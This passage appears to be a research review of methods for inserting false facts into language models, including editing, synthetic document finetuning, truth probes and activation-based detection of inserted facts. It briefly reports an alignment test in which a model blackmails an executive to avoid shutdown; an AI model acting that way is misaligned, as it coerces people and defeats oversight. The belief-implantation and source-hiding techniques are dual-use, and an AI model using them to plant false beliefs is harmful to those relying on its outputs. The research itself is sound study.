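A passage supporting the old answer almost eliminated AlphaEdit's effect, but the unedited model's answers were nearly as easy to change. A passage supporting the new answer raised the rate at which the unedited model gave that answer from 33.7 to 88.5 percent, so it abandoned most of its own learned answers after reading a few sentences. The loss of AlphaEdit's effect is therefore not strong evidence that the edit was superficial. The instructions told the model to use "the given information" as well as its own knowledge, and a model that follows the passage is doing roughly that.

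AlphaEdit was unusual in that, when given a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new answer less often than the unedited model did (5.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.0). Gu and colleagues suggest that editors work mainly by weakening the model's tendency to give its old answer, without establishing an equally strong replacement. That would make the model more dependent on its input.

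Unrelated passages did less damage to AlphaEdit's edits than to those of the other two editors. When the passages supported a third answer, models edited with AlphaEdit chose the new answer much less often and "uncertain" more often. Gu and colleagues call this "cognitive deadlock", but a careful reader might well choose "uncertain" if a passage credits Harding with the discovery and the only names offered are Aubert and Hind.

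### Repeated edits and later finetuning

Further training, unlike prefixes and passages, changes the weights that store the edit, so an inserted fact could survive every argument and still disappear when a developer next updates the model.

Gu and colleagues edited the same facts in three rounds, first inserting the right answers, then replacing them with false ones, and finally restoring the right ones. When given no passage, models edited with AlphaEdit chose the answer inserted in that round 79.4 percent of the time after the first round, 56.6 percent after the second and 56.8 percent after the third. For RLEdit the rates were 41.9, 8.4 and 27.8 percent. UltraEdit came closest to a full recovery, with 37.3 percent in the first round and 34.2 percent in the third, but its edits had made little difference to begin with.

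Gu and colleagues infer that conflicting edits leave a lasting residue in the weights, which makes later corrections harder. The experiment can't separate this effect from the general damage that AlphaEdit is known to cause as edits accumulate, and the model had gone through 2,000 edits by the third round. A control with three rounds of edits to different facts would show how much of the loss comes from reversing the same facts. Edits to other facts can cause losses, as they did with ROME and MEMIT in GPT-J.

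None of these experiments covers ordinary finetuning, such as training an edited model to follow instructions better or to write code. The equations behind the editing methods give no reason to expect an edit to survive it. ROME's condition $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$ holds exactly only at the moment of the edit. If later training changes $\hat{W}$, or changes an earlier layer so that the subject produces a different key, the output will drift away from $v_*$. AlphaEdit's formula has a term that protects earlier edits from later ones, but ordinary finetuning has no such term.

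Experiments are needed to show how much drift it would take to lose an edit. Learned facts have no special protection from finetuning either, but they usually appear in many contexts, and related facts support them. SDF also trains a fact into the model through many contexts, which might make it more durable than a single mechanistic edit. The fact's resistance to argument does not establish this durability, because an argument changes the model's input, not its weights.

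### Scrutiny, critique and debate

The belief-depth study applied the most direct forms of pressure. Slocum and colleagues used the same 24 false facts and the same methods as in their tests of generality, and began with plain open questions about each fact. They then made three changes to the setting:

- A system prompt told the model, "You were just finetuned on something false", and instructed it to answer from common sense and first principles.
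- The model received a text that agreed with the false fact and had to identify what was wrong with it.
- Claude Sonnet 4 argued with the model over four turns, pointing out contradictions and trying to convince it that the fact was false.

When the fact was inserted by prompting, belief dropped sharply if the system prompt called for scrutiny, and the model often abandoned the fact in debate. AlphaEdit also did badly when challenged, although it had implanted little belief to begin with. With SDF, the instruction to scrutinise lowered belief only slightly. Subtle falsehoods and false events from before the knowledge cutoff mostly survived all three challenges. Events after the cutoff did too, although the unedited model already found many of those plausible. Egregious falsehoods held up much less well, especially when the model had to critique a text.

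The models responded differently when challenged on a false story about Kansas. In August 2022, Kansas voters rejected a constitutional amendment that would have removed abortion rights protections, but in the inserted story it passed by 52 to 48 percent. When the system prompt warned of false training, the finetuned model answered that "according to verified information" the amendment had passed, while the prompted and AlphaEdit-edited models gave the true result. When asked to find the error in a text containing the false story, the finetuned model raised a confused point about a six-week abortion ban and repeated that the amendment had passed.

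In the most puzzling result, a model finetuned on a false inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but correctly identified it as false when asked to critique a text that asserted it. The model evidently still had access to both the true and the false law, and the task determined which one it used. On the behavioural view of belief, it had no settled belief about gravity.

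When Slocum and colleagues had a model critique an answer that agreed with the false fact, its belief in egregious falsehoods fell substantially, while its belief in more plausible ones changed less. In some cases the model found the error more easily if they attributed the answer to another model. Belief in egregious falsehoods also held up poorly when the model received complete descriptions of the true and false worlds side by side and had to choose between them.

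The finetuned models don't seem to be merely pretending. Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that the false fact was true. It gave the false answer to ordinary questions, but much less often once it had to scrutinise its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also gave the false answer far less often than the finetuned model for subtle falsehoods and for events from before the cutoff. Surrounding a question with up to ten distracting clauses made no difference to the finetuned models, so they don't give the false answer only when asked directly. Describing SDF to the model, either in the system prompt or in training before the fact was inserted, didn't help it reject the fact either.

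The debates were probably a weaker challenge than the description suggests. In the published exchange with the finetuned model about Kansas, Claude argued that a 52 to 48 result was too narrow to have changed the law immediately, which is a poor objection because a narrow majority is still a majority. Claude never told the model that voters had rejected the amendment. It also repeated the story's claim about opposition in suburban "Camden County", which doesn't exist in Kansas. In its own debate, the prompted model eventually called its account "problematic" but didn't give the true result either. Keeping a position against arguments like these is better evidence that a model stays steady under pressure than that it believes the inserted fact.

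### Longer reasoning with Qwen3-32B

A model might need time to notice that an inserted fact conflicts with other things it has learned. Slocum and colleagues therefore used SDF to insert six false facts into Qwen3-32B, a model trained to write out its reasoning before it answers. Two of the facts were egregious, two were subtle and two concerned events from before the cutoff. In every condition, the researchers instructed the model to think critically, consider how reliable its knowledge was and look for contradictions.

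None of four ways of lengthening the model's reasoning consistently reduced its belief in the false facts. Researchers asked for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps of thought, asked for increasingly rigorous analysis, or told the model to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day. They also forced it to use an exact number of tokens, cutting off reasoning that ran over and suppressing the stop signal when it fell short. They didn't go beyond 1,200 tokens, because by then the model only repeated itself.

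More reasoning didn't help, apparently because after taking an early position, the model usually used the rest of its reasoning to support it. It changed sides in at most 10 percent of cases. When it did, it tended to move towards the truth on egregious falsehoods and towards the false version on more plausible ones. In one example about cakes, its reasoning included the fact that 350 degrees is common advice, but it still settled on 450.

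Slocum and colleagues suggest that reasoning training gives models no incentive to question their firmly held beliefs. If so, the result may reflect how this model reasons more than how well the facts were inserted, and a model trained to check its assumptions could behave differently. The test also covered a narrow range, since 1,200 tokens is short for a reasoning model.

### Resistance to argument and responsiveness to evidence

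A belief can survive argument because it is well supported or because the person holding it is stubborn. A well-grounded belief should yield to good evidence, so not every refusal to give way is a sign of depth.

Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. Someone who is 95 percent sure has odds of 19 to 1. A report that is 100 times more likely if the claim is false should reduce these to 0.19 to 1, or about 16 percent. An objection that someone would have raised whether or not the claim was true should leave them at 19 to 1. A tester therefore has to vary the quality of the evidence to distinguish a well-supported belief from one that doesn't respond to evidence.

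By this standard, the finetuned models' resistance was partly reasonable. The warning about false training doesn't identify the false fact, and a model can't work out from first principles how Kansas voted. It can reason about gravity this way, because an inverse cube law conflicts with other physics it has learned. A sensible believer would therefore doubt the gravity claim more than the Kansas claim, which is the pattern Slocum and colleagues found.

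Even a stronger warning reduced belief only slightly. In one version, the system prompt included a warning that some of the model's recent answers had supported a false belief, and that it should question even its deeply held beliefs. On Harman's view, people should give up a belief once they learn that it came from a bad source. This warning comes close to telling the model that its belief came from one, so it should have had more effect.

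Slocum and colleagues also tested the same models in a simulated task in which a web search returned a detailed account of the true facts. Belief in the inserted fact dropped substantially, and far more than it did after warnings or debate. The same information had less effect when it came from a user, although the effect grew the more authoritative the user sounded. It had the least effect in the system prompt. This counts against the idea that the models simply resist all correction, since they could abandon the inserted fact when they had something specific to replace it with.

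For comparison, the experiment also tested learned facts by having the search return the false account to an unedited model. The model often adopted the falsehood, and for most classes of fact it moved about as far towards the false version as the finetuned model had moved towards the true one. So documents affected facts inserted by SDF much as they affected learned facts. In both cases, the models deferred to whatever looked like an authoritative source, whether or not it was accurate.

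Slocum and colleagues put a notice at the top of every training document saying that it was synthetic and intended to make language models believe something false. In another version, they also listed the document's untrue claims. When asked directly, the models could tell that such documents were unreliable. Yet after training on them, the models believed the plausible falsehoods about as strongly as they did after training without the notices. Belief weakened only for the egregious falsehoods. A person who learned the Kansas result from articles that were all marked as forgeries would have no good reason to believe it, however firmly they defended it afterwards.

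## Probes: whether the model represents the inserted fact as true

A model could defend an inserted fact throughout a debate while its activations still represented the fact as false. Its answers can't rule this out, because training can make a model assert a claim without changing how it represents that claim. Researchers therefore also look in the activations for a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones in general, and then check whether the inserted fact is represented more like the true statements or the false ones.

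### How a linear truth probe works

To build a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false, run the model on each one, and record the hidden state at one layer, usually at the statement's last token. They then fit a simple classifier to these vectors, often by logistic regression:

$$p(\text{true}\mid h) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ is a vector of the same length and $b$ is a single number. Fitting chooses $w$ and $b$ so that true statements get a probability close to 1 and false ones a probability close to 0. If $w\cdot h+b$ is 2, the probe gives a probability of 0.88, and if it is −2, 0.12. The probe is linear because its output depends only on how far the hidden state extends in one direction, $w$. A variant called mass-mean probing sets $w$ to the average hidden state of the true statements minus the average of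 the false ones. Researchers prefer such simple classifiers because a more powerful one might compute an answer that the model itself had not computed.

A probe's high score on the statements used to fit it is weak evidence that the model represents truth. The hidden state in Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 entries, and with that many dimensions a linear classifier can almost always separate 200 points, however they are labeled. Researchers therefore test the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects.

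A probe that passes this test shows that truth, or something correlated with it, is available at that layer in a simple form, but not that later layers use it. Of Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions for belief, a good probe can help to establish accuracy and uniformity, but establishing use requires changing the activations and observing the effect on the output. To conclude that an edited model treats the inserted fact as true because the probe classifies it as true, we must also assume that the probe tracks what the model treats as true among ordinary facts.

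### Standard probes on inserted facts

In the belief-depth study, Slocum and colleagues trained their standard probes on layer 35 of the edited Llama 3.3 70B models, using 200 statements built from DBpedia, a public database of facts about real entities. Each statement described an entity, such as a former Colombian airline, offered two categories for it, and ended with one of them as the assistant's answer. The probes learned to tell right answers from wrong ones, and could also tell true from false in simple statements from earlier research.

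The test gave the model each two-option question about an inserted fact twice, once followed by the inserted answer and once by the real one. An edit counted as successful only if the probe classified the inserted answer as true and the real answer as false, so a probe that accepted everything would have scored zero. Prompting and synthetic document finetuning (SDF) both scored high on most facts, but not on the most egregious ones. The high scores mean that both methods also changed how the probe classified the original fact.

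A "true" reading doesn't guarantee a belief that lasts, since prompted models with this reading often gave up the fact in debate. When Slocum and colleagues added the system prompt that warns of false training, the reading fell further for prompted facts than for finetuned ones. The probe seems to follow what the model is going along with at that moment, which changed less in the finetuned models.

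The probe's readings also depended on how the statements were formatted. When they were written as ordinary chat exchanges, its scores favoured the inserted facts less strongly, but they often favoured the false version in the unedited model too. The probe was probably not working well in this format, so these readings are not evidence for or against the edits.

A probe trained on multiple-choice questions could learn to detect whether an answer matches the model's own choice, because the model would choose the correct category for most questions about airlines and plants. The probe's reading would then repeat the result of an ordinary multiple-choice test without adding evidence about how the model represents the fact.

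### Adversarial probes

A standard probe is trained without inserted facts, so it can only measure how closely an inserted fact resembles ordinary truths along a direction chosen beforehand. Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which looks for any direction that separates inserted falsehoods from truths.

They used SDF to insert 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects they left untouched. For each of the 60 subjects, they trained a probe at layer 15 on statements about the other 59 and tested it on the held-out subject. Inserting 40 facts at 40,000 documents each takes a lot of compute, so they chose a smaller model and left out the ordinary web pages they otherwise mixed in.

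These probes were trained on inserted falsehoods labelled as false, and they correctly classified most of the held-out ones. They failed on all of the events after the knowledge cutoff and on three of the five false events from before it. As when the model was under pressure, the results varied with plausibility. The probes missed the falsehoods that conflicted least with what the model had learned.

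Slocum and colleagues describe the inserted facts that the probe failed to detect as "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. This claim is slightly stronger than the experiment supports. When the held-out fact was false, the probe had been trained on only 19 other inserted falsehoods, and it might have missed a separating direction that more examples would have revealed.

The true facts and the untouched subjects serve as controls. The researchers inserted the true facts using the same kind of machine-written documents as the false ones, so a probe that only detected synthetic training, or how recently the model had learned something, would have classified them as false too. The untouched subjects are used to test whether the probe still recognises what the model learned in ordinary training. When Slocum and colleagues left the inserted true facts out of the probe's training data,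 the probe could also use traces of the synthetic documents, and it detected more of the before-cutoff falsehoods. It still mostly classified two of the before-cutoff falsehoods, and all of the after-cutoff ones, as ordinary knowledge.

Leaving the web pages out of the training data may have made the falsehoods easier to detect, since *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that mixing unrelated text into the data for synthetic document finetuning (SDF) weakens the traces it leaves in the model's activations.

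### Hypotheticals and "normalness"

Slocum and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what an adversarial probe responds to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to a recognisable kind of text. They trained a mass-mean probe on all 60 subjects, measured how closely its direction matched each feature, and examined the 20 strongest matches by hand.

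As one would expect of a truth probe, features that respond to false claims about geography and history, or to conspiracy theories, pointed towards "false". But so did a feature that responds to imaginary physics questions, such as how much helium it would take to lift an elephant. Two of the features that pointed towards "true" had little to do with truth. One responds to statistical normality, and the other to cautious or traditional choices.

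Slocum and colleagues attribute the last two to the way the document generator writes. Its documents often present the inserted fact as surprising but true, and they use words for surprise and shock much more often than ordinary web pages do. The probe may therefore separate inserted falsehoods partly by the tone of the documents the model was trained on, which wouldn't be a sign of disbelief. Someone who learned that octopuses have three hearts from an article that called it astonishing may remember the fact as astonishing and still believe it.

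The feature for hypotheticals is harder to dismiss. It might mean that the model stores an inserted fact with suppositions, as a reader keeps the rules of a fictional world separate from the real ones. Or it might only reflect that inverse-cube gravity and elephants on balloons are both physically impossible. The choice of labels is a matter of judgement, and the analysis covers a single probe.

### Truth and its correlates

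Early probes became much less accurate when Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences. Their broader objection, as *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) summarises it, is that a probe may pick up any property that correlates with truth in the model's training data, such as being commonly believed. The problem is worst for probes trained without labels, which look for a property whose values for a sentence and its negation add up to one, as probabilities do. Popular belief meets that requirement almost as well as truth does. These probes also failed in tests where truth was not the most salient difference between the sentences.

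Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight published probes in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. Many of the probes failed to flag falsehoods when the models played characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as a conspiracy theorist. The researchers then built three datasets in which truth and a possible confounder pointed in opposite directions. Many probes tracked the confounder, such as whether the answer followed the instructions or how likely the model was to produce it.

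Compliance and likelihood can both confound probes of inserted facts. If a system prompt asserts the false fact, giving the inserted answer complies with the prompt, while finetuning on the fact makes that answer likely. A probe that tracked compliance and likelihood rather than truth could produce most of the standard results in the belief-depth study.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) argues that a probe's failure doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth, because a probe can fail even when a linear classifier could still recover the truth from the same activations. The probe fails because it was fitted only on cases where the model complies and the prescribed answer is also the true one. In those cases the labels for the prescribed answer and the true answer are identical, so more data of the same kind can't separate them.

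The remedy, as von Klinski and colleagues recommend, is to train probes on data where truth doesn't correlate with the features that usually accompany it. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) takes a related approach, looking for a single boundary between true and false statements that holds across many datasets. Using varied data helps against quirks that differ between datasets, but it helps less against popularity, since the true statements in nearly any collection of facts are also the ones most people accept.

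Another reply relies on intervention experiments. *Truth-value judgment in language models* describes earlier work that shifted a model's activations in a truth-related direction while it answered, which reduced its false statements. This suggests that the direction influences what the model writes. The probes in the belief-depth study only read the activations, so they provide no evidence of such an influence for inserted facts.

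Editing can also narrow down what a probe tracks. When Slocum and colleagues inserted the claim about the Kansas vote, they didn't change the result or what most people believe about it. If the probe's reading changes from false to true, the probe must therefore be responding to something about the model, not to whether the claim is true or widely believed. It could still be responding to how likely the model's answers are or how much training text asserts the claim.

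### Training a model to believe its prompt

Ordinary SDF requires a new training run for every set of facts. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to produce one model that believes any fact placed inside a special tag in its system prompt. The model was meant to treat that fact as its own knowledge, not as an instruction.

The method is called prompt-conditioned SDF. A language model first wrote about 10,000 false facts on 31 subjects, in the same four plausibility classes as in the belief-depth study. For each fact, other models wrote several hundred documents that assume it is true. Each training example is the tag containing one fact, followed by one document about that fact, and only the document's tokens count towards the error. Because the fact changes from example to example, memorising a particular falsehood helps the model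 less than learning to write as if whatever the tag contains is true.

Sutradhar and Roger also added documents about true facts to the training data so that the tag wouldn't become a sign of falsehood. They included ordinary questions with no tag, an empty tag or an irrelevant fact as well. When they trained on documents alone, the model often asserted the false facts even after they removed the tag.

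The main measure is the belief rate, the share of responses in which the model acts on the fact without naming the tag or the prompt as its source, even in its written reasoning. On simple questions about facts that weren't in the training data, the original Qwen3-8B had a belief rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and to 0.86 after training on 10,000, an increase of about 0.1 for each tenfold increase in the number of facts.

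Those test facts were easier than facts from elsewhere because they came from the same generator as the training facts. On false claims from two public datasets, one of them RippleEdits, the rate rose from about 0.16 with 100 training facts to about 0.6 with 4,000. The result also depends on the model. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 facts, the larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on the fact about 90 percent of the time, but at most 20 percent of its responses did so without naming the prompt. It had mostly learned to follow the tag openly.

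For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models with ordinary SDF, each on a single fact. The prompt-conditioned model did nearly as well as these models on Fermi estimates and questions about consequences for most classes of fact. Some of the questions were more direct than the test names suggest. For example, when the tag stated that Apple was founded in 1995, one question about consequences was how old the company is. On practical tasks, the prompt-conditioned model named the prompt as its source much more often than the SDF models did.

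It worked least well for events after the knowledge cutoff, although these are the easiest facts to insert with ordinary SDF. Sutradhar and Roger think this is because the model has no earlier knowledge of such events, and so attributes them to the text it has just been given. Ordinary SDF gives the model no such text.

In one test, a user asked about the tagged fact, then said that reliable sources contradict it, and finally claimed to have checked authoritative references that state the opposite. The prompt-conditioned model kept asserting the fact more often than the original model did with the same tag, but less often than the models with ordinary SDF. The models with ordinary SDF also did better than the prompt-conditioned model on questions that took the true fact for granted.

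Sutradhar and Roger then tried the method on an alignment test in which an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. A version of the 27-billion-parameter model also trained with reinforcement learning chose blackmail in 13 of 120 runs with no added fact, and in 8 of 120 when the tag marked the deployment as real. The difference is too small to show an effect. For facts about the model's own situation, they measured only behaviour and make no claim about belief.

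### Why training against the measure weakens it

Sutradhar and Roger added reinforcement learning to stop the model from naming its source. A language model judged each response, including the written reasoning, and gave a reward of 1 if the response treated the fact as true and never mentioned the tag or system prompt as its source, and 0 otherwise. This raised the belief rate further, to the level of ordinary SDF on some tests.

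But the reward is almost the same as the belief rate. Before this training, an answer that left out the source was informative, because the original model nearly always gave the source when it went along with a tagged fact. Suppose a model that believes the fact leaves out the source in 90 percent of its answers, and a model that merely follows the tag does so in 10 percent. An answer without the source is then nine times as likely from the model that believes the fact. If training raises the other model's rate to 90 percent too, leaving out the source no longer favours either explanation.

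Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that the model may have learned only to stop mentioning the tag. Their main measurements used different kinds of questions from those in training, which guards against memorised responses but not against a general habit of hiding the source. Earlier attempts show that the score can easily fail to reflect what the model believes. In one run with a higher learning rate, the model's reasoning shrank to almost nothing and its belief rate reached 1.0.

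Finetuning may also have weakened the measure, though less. The researchers discarded any training document that mentioned the tag, so the model had already trained on hundreds of thousands of texts that rely on a tagged fact without mentioning the tag.

### The Jacobian lens

Because they could no longer rely on behaviour alone, Sutradhar and Roger also read the model's activations. The logit lens works poorly when later layers would still have transformed the hidden state that it decodes. The Jacobian lens adds an estimate of what those layers do:

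$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_l\,h_l)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state after layer $l$. The matrix $J_l$ approximates the Jacobian, which describes how a small change in $h_l$ changes the final hidden state. The model's last steps, a rescaling ("norm") and the matrix $W_U$, then turn the result into a score for every token. Sutradhar and Roger fitted the lens to the original model on 24 general texts. They decoded the states in each layer and counted how many of the ten highest-scoring tokens were on a list of words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". The list included Chinese equivalents because Qwen's activations often decode to Chinese.

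The idea is that a model that repeats a claim it takes to be false will often be close to producing such words. The table gives the average count over layers 16 to 28, just after the model has read the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Falsity words among the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | False | 0.534 |
| Original Qwen3-8B | True | 0.007 |
| Ordinary SDF | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
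| Ordinary SDF | Another model's false fact | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |

The two rows for ordinary SDF are good evidence that the lens detects something specific, because those models stopped producing falsity words for the one fact they had learned but not for falsehoods they hadn't seen. The prompt-conditioned model produced hardly any falsity words for facts it had never trained on.

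The prompt-conditioned result could also arise if the model had learned not to evaluate anything inside the tag. Sutradhar and Roger placed simple false statements from earlier research in the system prompt, with and without the tag. In the original model, the count was 1.46 inside the tag and 1.74 outside it. In the trained models, it was almost exactly zero inside the tag, but it also fell to between 0.31 and 0.34 outside it. Training had therefore reduced the count for falsehoods in system prompts generally, and the tag nearly eliminated what remained. Refitting the lens to each trained model gave the same result, so an outdated lens doesn't explain it.

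A low count doesn't show that the model represents a fact as true, since a novelist's notes on an invented world needn't contain the word "false" either. If low counts reflected belief, they should predict which facts the model defends. They didn't for the prompt-conditioned model, where the correlation across 80 facts between the count and how often the model kept the fact after two objections was 0.03. After reinforcement learning it was −0.37, in the expected direction, with lower counts for facts the model kept more often. The lens thus gives some independent support to the claim that the model trained with reinforcement learning isn't privately rejecting the facts, but it hardly distinguishes believing a fact from ceasing to question it.

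### Real and invented entities

Finetuning can change how a model represents claims that nobody meant to edit, which complicates every comparison between an inserted fact and ordinary truths. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, measured this with the names of things. They gave the model questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" (tavoxidine is an invented name), started its answer with "It is", and compared the probabilities of the two possible endings. The model's belief that an entity $e$ is real is roughly

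$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real})+P(\text{fictional})}$$

averaged over several wordings and system prompts. Subtracting the average for invented entities from the average for real ones gives the separation between them. A value of 1 means that the model tells them apart perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't distinguish them at all.

Sutradhar and Roger ran a version of this test on their own models, using 24 invented names unrelated to the inserted facts and a real counterpart for each.

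| Qwen3-8B | Real entities | Invented entities | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| Ordinary SDF, average of 25 models | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on a single false fact made the models much more likely to treat the Ondari River or the Casparian Prize as real. Famous fiction was less affected, and its separation fell from 0.992 to 0.925 after ordinary SDF.

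Nutter and colleagues found larger effects in models trained on documents that describe a fictional AI company and how its language model behaves. In Qwen3-14B, the average probability that Harry Potter is real rose from 1 to 55 percent. Inserting five false facts had a smaller effect, lowering the separation for made-up entities from 87 to 67 points out of 100.

The exact percentages may be unreliable because the formula ignores most of what the model might have written. For most of Nutter and colleagues' questions, the two endings together had a median probability below 5 percent. When the researchers let the models finish the answers freely, measured belief in famous fiction was much lower, but belief in made-up entities stayed high and the differences between methods were generally in the same direction.

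Nutter and colleagues have evidence that this confusion isn't a necessary result of believing something false. Most applications of SDF train a finished chat model, but Nutter and colleagues ran the LoRA training on the pretrained model, before any chat training, and then added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. This "grafting" inserted the five false facts somewhat less strongly, at 82 out of 100 compared with 93, but kept the separation at about 80 points. In another experiment, they trained the pretrained model on the documents and then repeated the chat training on a small scale. The resulting model accepted the invented company and its AI as real, but its belief in other made-up entities was only 5 points above a control model's. The damage seems to come largely from applying SDF to a model that has already had its chat training.

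In the belief-depth study, Slocum and colleagues trained finished chat models but put a fixed tag in front of every document. In Nutter and colleagues' tests, such a tag roughly halved the belief in made-up entities, but the models also expressed the trained behaviour less strongly. The problem may therefore be milder in the belief-depth study's models than in models trained without the tag.

If finetuning makes a model more accepting of claims in general, an inserted fact can score closer to "true" on a truth probe, along with many claims that nobody inserted. Testers should therefore compare its score with those of similar falsehoods that weren't in the training documents.

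Nutter and colleagues also applied truth probes to statements that the entities exist. Both the probes and the questions show a smaller gap between real and made-up entities after SDF, but they conflict on how it narrows. The questions show made-up entities becoming more credible, whereas in Qwen3-14B the probes mainly show real ones becoming less credible, falling from 76 to 60 percent, while made-up ones rise only from 45 to 50. Even before training, the probe separated the two groups poorly, with a gap of 30 points compared with 87 for the questions.

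### Disbelief and support

The adversarial probes show that inserted falsehoods differ from truths in some way that a classifier can use, but not that the model represents the falsehoods as false. The sparse autoencoder points to differences, such as a tone of surprise, that involve no judgement about truth. In their summary of the belief-depth study, Slocum and colleagues take an accurate probe as a sign that the model's representations "know" an inserted fact is false, even if its behaviour doesn't show this. In the full study, however, they warn that a fact can be distinguishable without being disbelieved.

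Intervening on the model's activations would provide better evidence of disbelief. Researchers could shift them along the direction that marks an inserted fact as different and test whether the model then drops the fact or defends it more firmly. If its answers stayed the same, the direction would be a by-product of training that doesn't affect whether the model accepts the fact.

A "true" reading also can't establish that a belief is supported, because even a perfect probe would show only what the model now treats as true, not what the belief is based on. Such a probe of the clairvoyant Norman's brain would classify his ungrounded belief about the President as true. Similarly, a single sentence in a tag, with no source or argument, was enough to lower the prompt-conditioned model's falsity reading to the level of a true fact.

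## Traces of acquisition: whether inserted facts can be told from learned ones

A model that treats an inserted fact as true may still carry traces of how it acquired that fact. Training does not record where a fact came from, but a fact that was added late, or that an editing method wrote into a single weight matrix, might still leave unusual weights or activations. Such traces bear on Goldman's puzzle about forgotten evidence, because the model's present state would then differ between an inserted fact and a learned one.

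Researchers have looked in activations, output probabilities and weights for signs that a fact was inserted rather than learned. Their methods are meant to detect a fact's origin, so they should work equally well whether the fact is true or false.

### Six datasets in a known order

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, tested whether a model's activations reflect when it learned something. So that they knew the training order, they finetuned a Llama 3.2 model with 1 billion weights on six datasets, one after another, with five passes over each. The datasets contained questions and answers about 16,000 famous people, such as when they were born and what they did, and each person appeared in only one dataset. To keep the model from using what it had learned in pretraining, they replaced every name with a random string such as "sjdhf". A second version used phrases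 such as "prickly cyan mouse" and much more varied sentences.

After the last stage, they asked the model about each name in a wording that it hadn't met in finetuning, such as what "sjdhf" means. They then averaged the activations over all the names from one stage:

$$c_i = \frac{1}{|E_i|}\sum_{e \in E_i} h(e)$$

Here $E_i$ is the set of names in stage $i$, and $h(e)$ is the hidden state at the question's last token, in layer 13 of 16. They used the difference $c_1 - c_6$, averaged over several prompts and two finetuning runs, as an axis. When they projected the six averages onto a plane containing this axis, the averages lay almost on a straight line, in exactly the order of training.

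The four middle stages fell in order along the axis drawn from the first stage to the last, including in two further runs that weren't used to draw it. This is more informative than the positions of the first and last stages, which the axis puts at opposite ends by construction. An axis based only on stages 5 and 6 also ordered all six stages correctly, although one based on stages 1 and 2 put a few neighbouring stages in the wrong order. The lines from the four runs were roughly parallel, so Krasheninnikov and colleagues suspected that the direction already existed before finetuning.

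The averages lined up even though the individual points overlapped a great deal. To find out how well a single name's stage could be identified, the researchers trained linear probes on 80 percent of the names from two stages and tested them on the rest. The probes distinguished stage 1 from stage 6 with more than 90 percent accuracy for the random strings and about 80 percent for the natural phrases. They did worse on neighbouring stages, especially early ones. Accuracy was at chance, 50 percent, when the researchers mixed the six datasets from the start, used a model without finetuning, or shuffled the labels.

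The result also held for three Qwen2.5 models and for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model finetuned with LoRA, where accuracy was about 85 percent. Repetition isn't necessary, since one pass over five times as many different examples worked as well as five passes.

### Why the direction is not a timestamp

To test whether the axis marks a name's first or latest appearance in training, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the finished model on one of the six datasets again, as a seventh stage. That dataset's average moved to the "most recent" end, so the axis doesn't mark first appearance. The extra stage sometimes also reversed the order of the datasets that had originally followed the repeated one.

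The amount of training matters as well as recency. When one stage lasted 15 passes instead of five, its average moved further towards the recent end. The researchers expect that a long stage followed by a very short one could appear in the wrong order.

In another experiment, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the six-stage model for 30 more passes on all the datasets shuffled together, so that every name had appeared equally recently. Accuracy in telling stage 1 from stage 6 fell to about 63 percent for the random strings and about 60 percent for the phrases, with most of the loss in the first few passes. This is harder to explain, because a pure recency signal should have disappeared. The researchers suggest that training leaves the difference in place because it doesn't increase the error.

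The axis may partly measure familiarity. Names from datasets that the model hadn't yet trained on lay at the far end, beyond the oldest stages, and an axis running from "never seen" to "seen" also put the stages in order. A model could be more confident about names it was trained on recently. To test this, the researchers matched early and late names on six properties of the activations, such as their length, and separately on seven properties of the output, such as how evenly the model spread its probability over the possible next tokens, then retrained the probes on the matched examples. Compared with discarding the same number of examples at random, matching lowered accuracy further at only two of the last ten token positions. Matching on the uncertainty and variety of 20 sampled continuations lowered accuracy by several percentage points at most of the positions. Confidence therefore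 explains part of the signal, but the simple measures of it leave most of the signal unexplained.

### From finetuning stages to edits

All six stages in this experiment were finetuning stages that used the same kind of data and the same procedure. The experiment didn't compare a fact learned in pretraining with one inserted by editing. Those two would differ in much more than when the model acquired them.

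The names were also new to the model, whereas many edits concern subjects that appeared thousands of times in its training data. An edit to the Space Needle's location, for example, adds one new claim about a familiar subject. A smaller experiment by Krasheninnikov and colleagues is closer to this case. They included every person in both of two training stages but used different questions in each, so the model might learn someone's date of birth in the first stage and their occupation in the second. Probes identified which stage had contained a particular question only about 60 percent of the time, and mixed training removed the signal entirely. The evidence that activations show when the model learned a particular fact about a name is therefore much weaker than the evidence that they show when it last trained on that name.

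Facts inserted by synthetic document finetuning (SDF) might be easier to date when they introduce new names, as the story about Dr Elena Marconi and the Fibonacci sequence did. But a recent date doesn't show that a fact was fabricated, because developers' corrections to outdated facts are also recent, as were the true facts that Slocum and colleagues inserted as controls.

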